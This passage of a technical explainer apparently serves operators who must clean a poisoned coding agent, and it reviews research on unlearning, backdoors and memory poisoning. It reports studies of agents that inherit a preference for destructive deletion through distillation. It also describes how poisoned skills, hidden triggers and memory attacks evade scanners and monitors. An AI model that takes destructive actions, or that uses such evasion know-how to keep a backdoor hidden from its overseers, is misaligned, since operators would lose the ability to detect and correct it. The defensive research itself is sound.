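But majority voting suits coding agents poorly, because twenty agents would rarely write the same sequence of commands and running them all would cost twenty times as much as running one. Newer designs keep one language model and train small additions to it on separate parts of the data. X mentions two from 2025: S3T, which isolates data in a sequence of adapter-like components, and LMEraser, which divides private data among separately tuned prompts. The company in the running example could try a simpler design, such as training one adapter on each month's or each client's logs and having software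 pick one for each task. It could then withdraw an adapter without retraining anything, although each adapter would learn from less data.

### Grouping records by date or source

Placing records in shards at random makes sense if every record is equally likely to need deleting. But poisoned records usually have something in common, such as a web page, an account or a month. Suppose the company had divided its 200,000 trajectories into 20 shards at random. Every shard would almost certainly contain some of the 200 poisoned trajectories and need retraining. If each shard instead held one month's logs, and the agents had opened the page in only one month, the company would have to retrain on only one shard of 10,000 trajectories. It could also discard that whole shard, which would remove any poisoned trajectories from that month that it had failed to find.

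Bourtoule and colleagues tested a similar idea for privacy requests. They simulated users in three countries with different rates of deletion and grouped the records by how likely their owners were to want them removed. The grouping reduced the expected amount of retraining, but accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%, probably because the shards were unequal in size.

They didn't study poisoning. Grouping makes it easier to clean up after an attack, but it may also make the attack more likely to succeed. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the number of poisoned examples a model is trained on matters more than their share of the training data. Placing 200 poisoned examples at random would give each of the 20 models about ten, perhaps too few to teach any of them the payload. Grouping would give all 200 to one model, which might well learn the payload, while the other 19 couldn't. The danger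 is greater if the system picks one adapter for each task, because no other model can then outvote the poisoned one.

### Making removal slow on purpose

An attacker can also choose records that are expensive to remove. For some simple models, researchers have developed certified removal, which comes with a proof of the approximate kind described in the previous section. Instead of retraining, the software makes a quick correction $\Delta\theta$ to the weights. Each correction leaves a small error, so the software keeps an upper limit $\beta$ on the total:

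$$\beta \leftarrow \beta + \gamma\,\|X\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|\,\|X\Delta\theta\|$$

$X$ is the remaining data and $\gamma$ is a constant that depends on the loss function. Once $\beta$ passes a fixed threshold, the proof no longer holds and the software has to retrain from scratch, which takes about a thousand times as long as a correction.

Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, altered training records slightly so that removing them would push $\beta$ up quickly. An attacker could submit such records through ordinary user accounts and later ask for their deletion. Across four datasets, the number of removals the software could handle before a full retraining fell by 67–94%, in the worst case from 132 to about 8. The models' accuracy hardly changed, so monitoring it would not reveal the attack. The attack worked almost as well when the attacker had only similar data, not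 the real training set.

The tests used logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for language models. SISA has no error limit to exceed, but someone with enough accounts could force it to retrain almost everything, since 60 scattered deletion requests affect about 19 of 20 shards. Processing requests in batches would at least limit this to one full retraining per batch.

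### Poisoned records that nobody found

Retraining removes the effects of poisoned data only if the operator finds that data and excludes it. If an attacker has placed 1,000 poisoned trajectories in the training data and the operator finds 90% of them, 100 remain, which was enough to install a backdoor in Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service test. Retraining did worse than Potion's direct edits to the weights because some of the poison had not been identified.

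Returning to an earlier checkpoint avoids this problem if the checkpoint predates the first adversarial record. An operator who is unsure of that date can choose an older checkpoint. Doing so discards more of what the model has learned, but the operator can measure that loss, whereas the number of missed records is unknown.

### Logs written by an infected model

Even if the company finds every trajectory with the malicious download, the remaining logs may not be safe to train on. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They threw out any answer that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes named the teacher's.

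The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same base model. For example, a preference didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues argue that if a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, learning to match the teacher's answers on any subject moves its weights towards the teacher's, so it can pick up other traits too.

The company could easily meet this condition. Its infected agent is a base model with a poisoned adapter. If the company detaches that adapter and trains a new one for the same base model on the agent's filtered logs, the infected agent is the new adapter's teacher.

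Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested almost this situation. They trained a teacher agent to prefer deletion over reversible options, then collected 400 of its trajectories on safe tasks such as reading files and writing reports. They discarded every trajectory that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 patterns for words like "delete" and "erase". They trained a student with the same base model on the rest, then gave it ambiguous tasks in a simulated system where its actions took effect.

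| Model | Chose a destructive action first | Episodes that ended in destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained to use reversible actions | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the teacher that preferred deletion | 24.9% | 33.9% |

Fine-tuning on short, decisive plans can make an agent act hastily whatever its teacher prefers, but the middle row shows that this accounts for only a small part of the increase. The researchers also had another model search 1,200 filtered trajectories for any hint of deletion. It removed one trajectory, and the students trained afterwards were no safer. However, results varied widely between training runs. In a simpler test without real consequences, three students chose destruction first in 9%, 38% and 60% of trials.

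Dang and colleagues couldn't establish what transmitted the habit. Their filter removed 39–84% of the biased teacher's trajectories but almost none of the other teachers', so the selection of surviving tasks may itself have transmitted some of it. That can't be the whole explanation, because with larger models the filter kept most of the data and the habit still transferred.

### Whether a backdoor can pass this way

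A general habit seems to pass from teacher to student models more easily than a backdoor. When Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to be destructive only after a trigger phrase, its students inherited none of this behavior. But this was a weak test, because the teacher had learned the rule poorly.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a stronger teacher, which answered in French 95.5% of the time when a prompt contained a female name. Students trained only on the teacher's number lists answered in French 23.5% of the time for female names and never for male names. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each step, which contain far more information than the text alone. A student trained on the text alone needed 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and its rate of French answers reached 17% before falling to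 8.5%.

The company has far fewer than 4.5 million logs, and they contain only text. However, a log of a coding task is longer than a list of numbers and much closer in subject to the payload. The risk of passing on a backdoor is probably lower than the risk of passing on a habit such as downloading helper programs too readily, but it can't be estimated from either experiment.

### Changing the base model

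Training a different base model on the filtered logs should reduce the risk. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a copy of Qwen trained on another Qwen model's number lists named that model's favourite animal in 57–80% of answers, compared with a few percent for a Llama model. Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer between two model families when the trait was skill at counting letters.

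Transfer doesn't strictly require a shared base model, however. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found transfer, though usually faint, between small models that differed in their starting weights, training data or architecture. Among students that clearly picked up the teacher's preference, the median increase was 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when they had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order. Other research cited in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* found that ordinary language carries traits between model families more readily than numbers do. An agent's logs are full of ordinary language, so switching to a new base model is a useful precaution but may not prevent transfer.

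Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. In their tests, it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of an adapter. Tang and colleagues did find it after training all the weights, though in a far smaller model. The dispute makes little difference to the company, which trains adapters.

Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends heavily on the student having the same system prompt in training and in use. In one case, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the original system prompt and 12.9% with none, compared with 8.9% before training. A company's agent normally has the same system prompt in both settings, so this dependence wouldn't protect it either.

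Reading the logs more carefully is unlikely to help, since people can't see the patterns. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests comparing a model's internal activity before and after training, which can reveal what it has learned. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that combines models trained on several datasets, only a few of which are affected. This keeps the trait out of the answers, but the models trained on the affected data still learn it.

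The safer course is to leave out every log the infected agent wrote, including those with no sign of the download, and to have a restored agent repeat the most useful tasks. This requires a record of which version of the agent wrote each log, covering its memory and skills as well as its weights. The teacher model in Cloud and colleagues' experiment had ordinary weights and got its trait from a prompt telling it what to love, so an agent with a clean model and a poisoned skill in its prompt could pass on a trait too. The cut-off date is therefore the day the agent first stored the payload, which may be weeks before the company trained the adapter.

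## Finding the infected layer and testing the purge

An agent's skill library and its model's weights have to be purged separately, the first by withdrawing skills and the second by retraining. If the company in the running example sees the malicious download again, it needs to know which one caused it. It can't tell by watching the agent, because the download looks the same in either case.

### Memory attacks that look like a faulty model

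In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) examined how an investigator could get the diagnosis wrong. They set up three agents that wrote reports together and shared a store of 90 ordinary policy documents. They then added a document that looked like another compliance policy but led the agents to include prohibited customer or patient identifiers. The models' weights did not change.

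The researchers took 64 cases of confirmed harm and applied three existing methods for finding the cause of an agent's failure. One method attributed all 64 cases to the model, another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to memory, and the third classified all 64 as ambiguous. The paper's headline claim, that all 64 cases were attributed to the model, is therefore true of only one method. Some of the cases may be repeats, since 25 came from a defence experiment that seems to have used only eight planted documents.

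Ahad and colleagues also prove that any logs from an agent with poisoned memory could have come from a badly trained model with clean memory. An investigator therefore can't be certain of the cause from logs alone, though they may contain good clues. In its recorded reasoning, one model cited the planted document as its authority in 59 of 65 cases.

Automated log monitoring has a similar problem. In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), a detector of memory attacks raised false alarms in 41.2% of harmless sessions across 13 models. An agent that looks up a deadline and emails its team performs the same operations as one that looks up a secret and emails an attacker. The operations differ only in the email address, which the detector ignored.

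A company that wrongly blames the model will retrain it and leave the payload in memory. Ahad and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a firm that retrains after each violation, after which the planted document causes another. They also count 31 real organisations as stuck in this cycle, but their introduction describes the same 31 as companies that were poisoning AI assistants' memory.

The researchers did much better when they removed one document at a time, starting with those the agents retrieved most often, and reran the task until the harm stopped. This identified the planted document in 21 of 24 attacks and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios. In the three failures, the model kept producing patient identifiers after the document was removed, apparently because it had picked them up from earlier reports. The test could also miss an attack spread over several documents,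 since removing any one of them might not stop the harm.

### Swapping the weights and the library

The company can apply the same idea to whole layers. It builds four copies of its agent on an isolated machine, one for each combination of suspect or clean weights and suspect or clean skill library. The clean weights are the original model without the adapter, and the clean library is a backup from before the agent opened the attacker's page. All four copies get the same tasks, tools and instructions, and each starts with an empty memory and a fresh copy of the project.

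| Both clean | Only weights suspect | Only library suspect | Both suspect | Likely location of the payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No download | No download | Download | Download | The library |
| No download | Download | No download | Download | The weights |
| No download | Download | Download | Download | Both, and either is enough |
| No download | No download | No download | Download | Both, and each needs the other |
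| Download | Any result | Any result | Any result | Somewhere else, or one of the "clean" copies is infected |
| No download | No download | No download | No download | Unknown |

The result in the last row does not rule out an infection. The tests may have missed the trigger, or the payload may be in something the company replaced in all four copies, such as the memory or the build script.

A payload that needs both layers is the easiest to remove only partly. *Lethe* (2025) mentions a backdoor that works only when all the pieces of its trigger are present in different parts of the prompt. An agent's skills become part of its prompt, so a skill could supply one of the pieces. Similarly, the company's adapter may have learned to follow the wording on the attacker's page, and the build skill may repeat that wording. Withdrawing the skill would stop the downloads, but the adapter would still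 follow the wording if the agent found it on another page.

Real results will be rates, which are harder to read than a yes or no. Suppose the download never appears when both layers are clean, and appears in 10% of tasks with only the weights suspect, 8% with only the library suspect and 60% with both. Two independent causes would produce a combined rate of about

$$1 - (1-0.10)(1-0.08) = 17\%$$

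The other 43 points suggest that the layers are working together.

Replacing one layer can also change how the agent uses the other. A clean model might never load the poisoned skill, which would make the library look harmless, so the company should check the logs for which skills each copy loaded. It should also run the test on its own agent software, because results can differ between programs. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reran the same memory attacks while changing one component at a time. Replacing the built-in memory with Mem0 lowered the attack success rate by 4.2 to 13.5 percentage points in the agent program OpenClaw. In another program, Hermes, the same change raised the rate from 34.8% to 48.7% with one of the models.

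### The order of cleaning

Cleaning only the skill library or replacing only the adapter may not be enough, because each can reinfect the other. A model with a poisoned adapter can write the download into new skills. An agent that follows a poisoned skill produces logs of successful runs that contain the download, and the company may train its next adapter on those logs.

The company should therefore work in this order:

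1. Stop the agent from saving new skills, and stop all training on its logs.
2. Copy the weights, library and logs, because cleaning will destroy evidence that the swap test needs.
3. Run the swap test and clean every layer that may be infected.
4. Test the cleaned layers separately and together.
5. Resume skill writing and training only after both layers have passed.

Once both kinds of learning have stopped, the layers can't reinfect each other, so the company can clean them in either order. Restarting either one too early brings the risk back. For example, if skill writing resumes while the adapter is still infected, the company may have to clean the library again.

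The drawback is that the agent stops improving. A product that retrains every five hours, as Cursor's does, would miss about 34 updates in a week.

Chen and colleagues' survey of self-evolving agents found little evidence on whether repairs last once an agent starts learning again. The company should repeat its tests after the agent adds its first new skills and after its first training update, before releasing either to users.

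### Comparing the purged agent with a clean one

The company should compare the purged agent with an otherwise identical agent that was never exposed to the adversarial instructions. Saleh and colleagues made a similar comparison in their tests of deleted secrets, and their results show how such a test can go wrong.

Two of the models, Mistral and Phi-3, had an official score of zero recovery, but their raw replies contained the secret in 77 and 78 of 104 cases respectively. The prompt asked for the answer inside a nested field, and the scoring software read only the top level. Similarly, a company that searches its agent's output for the attacker's exact server address could miss a download if, for instance, the agent builds the address from two variables.

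Testing can also spread the content it is meant to detect. In the 76 cases where the model Qwen revealed a deleted secret, a new session repeated the secret 64 times. When the researchers let the agent save the recovered secret first, the new session repeated it in all 76. Saving made little consistent difference in the other two models, but testing a disposable copy of the agent is still safer.

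Testing the weights alone can be misleading too. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, introduced AUBench, which uses 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. They took two models that had learned the answers and used unlearning methods to make them forget 5% of the authors. Then they added a memory store, a search tool, or both. Each cell in the table gives Qwen3-8B's score on the forgotten authors, then its score on the others. A score of 100 means the wording completely matches the reference answer.

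| Unlearning method | Model alone | With memory | With search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6 / 43.4 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gradient ascent with retention | 20.9 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 52.6 | 4.1 / 5.3 | 14.5 / 45.3 |
| Gradient ascent, staying close to the original model's answers | 16.8 / 19.1 | 30.1 / 48.8 | 14.9 / 18.7 | 36.9 / 63.0 |
| NPO | 21.9 / 24.7 | 27.5 / 51.6 | 10.7 / 15.1 | 18.3 / 52.8 |

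The method that seemed to forget most when the model was tested alone had the worst result in the complete agent, where its score on forgotten authors rose from 16.8 to 36.9. The reason is unclear because the paper is inconsistent about what the added stores contained. One passage describes records for all 200 authors, in which case the agent could have looked up the answers. According to another, the stores held nothing about the forgotten authors. In that case, the extra material might have helped the model recall knowledge still in its weights, or use more of the expected words. The main comparison also lacks a model that never learned about the authors, so it doesn't show what score to expect without that knowledge.

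The lowest score, 4.1, doesn't show successful forgetting, because the agent gave an empty answer to 58% of those questions. *K-Bench* (2026) reports a similar case, in which an agent leaked almost nothing during its tasks but chose the right answer 95% of the time in a forced-choice test. A purge test should therefore count empty answers and abandoned tasks separately from safe behaviour.

### Trying to bring the payload back

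In *MemCut*, 85–99% of the secrets could still be recovered from the remaining evidence after the original disclosure was deleted, so the company should also ask more than the obvious question. For the coding agent, a wider test would include different kinds of failing build, reworded requests, partial versions of the attacker's text, and skills similar to the withdrawn one.

A relearning test can reveal a payload that unlearning has suppressed but not removed. The company fine-tunes a copy of the purged model and a copy of a never-exposed model on the same examples, then compares how many each needs before the download appears. If the purged copy needs ten and the clean copy needs a hundred, the purged model probably still carries part of the payload. The company should also try unrelated examples, since those were enough to reverse unlearning in the experiment by Łucki and colleagues.

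### Checking that useful skills survive

An operator could pass all these tests by deleting everything the agent has learned. MemSecBench is useful here because it measures what a cleanup destroys as well as what it removes. Each of its 310 cases has three stages:

1. **Write.** The agent meets malicious content during an ordinary task and may save it to memory. In one case, a supplier's document describes a temporary payment procedure that ends on June 30, and the agent saves the procedure without the date.
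2. **Execute.** A user later requests something harmless, such as processing an invoice. The attack succeeds if the agent recalls the malicious memory, acts on it and causes the specified harm.
3. **Forget.** Starting from another copy of the poisoned memory, the agent receives a general request to clean up. The request doesn't identify the malicious entry. The repair succeeds only if that entry is gone or harmless and every required good memory is still there.

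Chen and colleagues ran the cases on 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and model. On average, the malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases, and the full attack succeeded in 50.3%. The cleanup removed the malicious content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases but kept all the good memories in only 62.5%, and it did both in 56.1%. An operator who checked only for the malicious entry would have wrongly counted about 30% of the poisoned cases as successful repairs, because the cleanup had also removed useful memories.

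The memory system A-MEM had both the highest repair rate (93.3%, in OpenClaw with GPT-5.5) and the lowest (21.2%, in Hermes with DeepSeek-V4-Pro). These figures are somewhat uncertain because each case ran once per combination and the judge model agreed with human reviewers only about 91% of the time.

The benchmark also never gives the cleaned agent the invoice to process, a step that a purge test needs. Execute and Forget start from separate copies of the poisoned memory, and the judge decides whether a repair worked by comparing the memory before and after. The company should rerun the harmful task after the cleanup, then give the agent ordinary work that depends on the skills the company meant to keep.

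### Searching for an unknown trigger

A test is much stronger if it includes the trigger. The company knows one likely trigger, a failing build, but its adapter may respond to something else. Several methods published in 2026 search for unknown triggers.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner based on common signs of a backdoor. Backdoored models tend to repeat fragments of their poisoned training data when they receive only the markers that normally frame a conversation. A trigger also draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its answer unusually predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need the exact wording. It collects the fragments and ranks possible triggers by how strongly they produce these effects.

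The scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. The backdoors in the poisoned models produced a fixed output. Microsoft says triggers are harder to reconstruct when the output varies, as it does with insecure code. A coding agent could write the malicious download in many ways, so its trigger may be one of the harder ones to reconstruct.

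In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean public model to reproduce a suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns how the suspect normally works but not what it does when triggered, so the two should differ most on prompts close to the trigger. They rank 518 groups of test prompts by this difference. A perfect ranking, with the groups most relevant to the trigger at the top, would score 1.

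The ranking scored 0.78 for a backdoor triggered by gushing messages about Harry Potter, while a random order scored 0.18. For a backdoor triggered by a fixed string, the scores were 0.40 and 0.17. The method needs test prompts that come near the trigger, and the researchers had deliberately included some. They also found only weak signs of memorised training data in one of their own backdoors, which suggests Microsoft's scanner might have missed it.

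*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for the trigger without running the model. The method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions, then finds the token to which the suspect has become unusually sensitive. The top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. An attacker who knew the method and controlled the training could defeat it without weakening the backdoor, but the company's attacker only published a web page and has no control over the training. However, the tested models had at most about half a billion weights, and a trigger such as a failing build may not correspond to any one token.

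None of these methods can certify that a model is clean. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) flagged all three backdoored models in a test, but it also rated all five clean ones suspicious. Khilar cites proofs that an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide some backdoors from any practical inspection. Backdoors that arrive through training data may be easier to find. Khilar cites an argument that an investigator with the weights can reconstruct any trigger that ordinary training can teach a model to recognise.

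The company can also watch for triggered inputs while the agent works. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), most detectors reliably recognised a simple trigger once the model had learned the backdoor well, but detectors that examine the model's internal representations had more difficulty with a trigger that depended on context.

### How much a clean result proves

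Suppose the purged agent completes $n$ test tasks without the download. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Trials without a failure | Example | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Clean models that Microsoft's scanner correctly passed | 21% |
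| 14 | Harmless scenarios in the test by Ahad and colleagues | 19% |
| 15 | SkillJack tasks in which blocking risky actions stopped the attack | 18% |
| 299 | | 1% |
| 2,995 | | 0.1% |

About 300 clean trials are therefore enough to put the rate below 1%, but a single failure raises the requirement to 473. The trials also need to be different tasks, drawn from the range of work the agent will do, because giving the agent the same failing build 300 times shows only how it handles that build.

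The company needs more runs if a clean agent sometimes does the same thing. Suppose a never-exposed agent downloads an unreviewed program in 2% of builds and the purged agent does so in 4%. The company would need about 1,140 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Even a very large test says nothing about a trigger that it doesn't contain. If a share $q$ of the test tasks includes the trigger, and the payload runs in a share $r$ of those, the failure rate in the test is

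$$p = qr$$

When $q$ is zero, the agent will pass even if the payload runs every time the trigger appears. Random sampling is unlikely to catch a rare trigger. If the trigger occurs in one ordinary task in 100,000, a random set of 300 tasks has only a 0.3% chance of including it. The trigger may be much more common in real use than in the tests, because the attacker can put it on any page the agent is likely to open.

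Some triggers can't appear in an ordinary test task. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions backdoors whose trigger is spread over a whole conversation, and others that activate when someone fine-tunes the model. A model with a fine-tuning backdoor could pass all 2,995 trials and start adding the download after the company next fine-tunes it.
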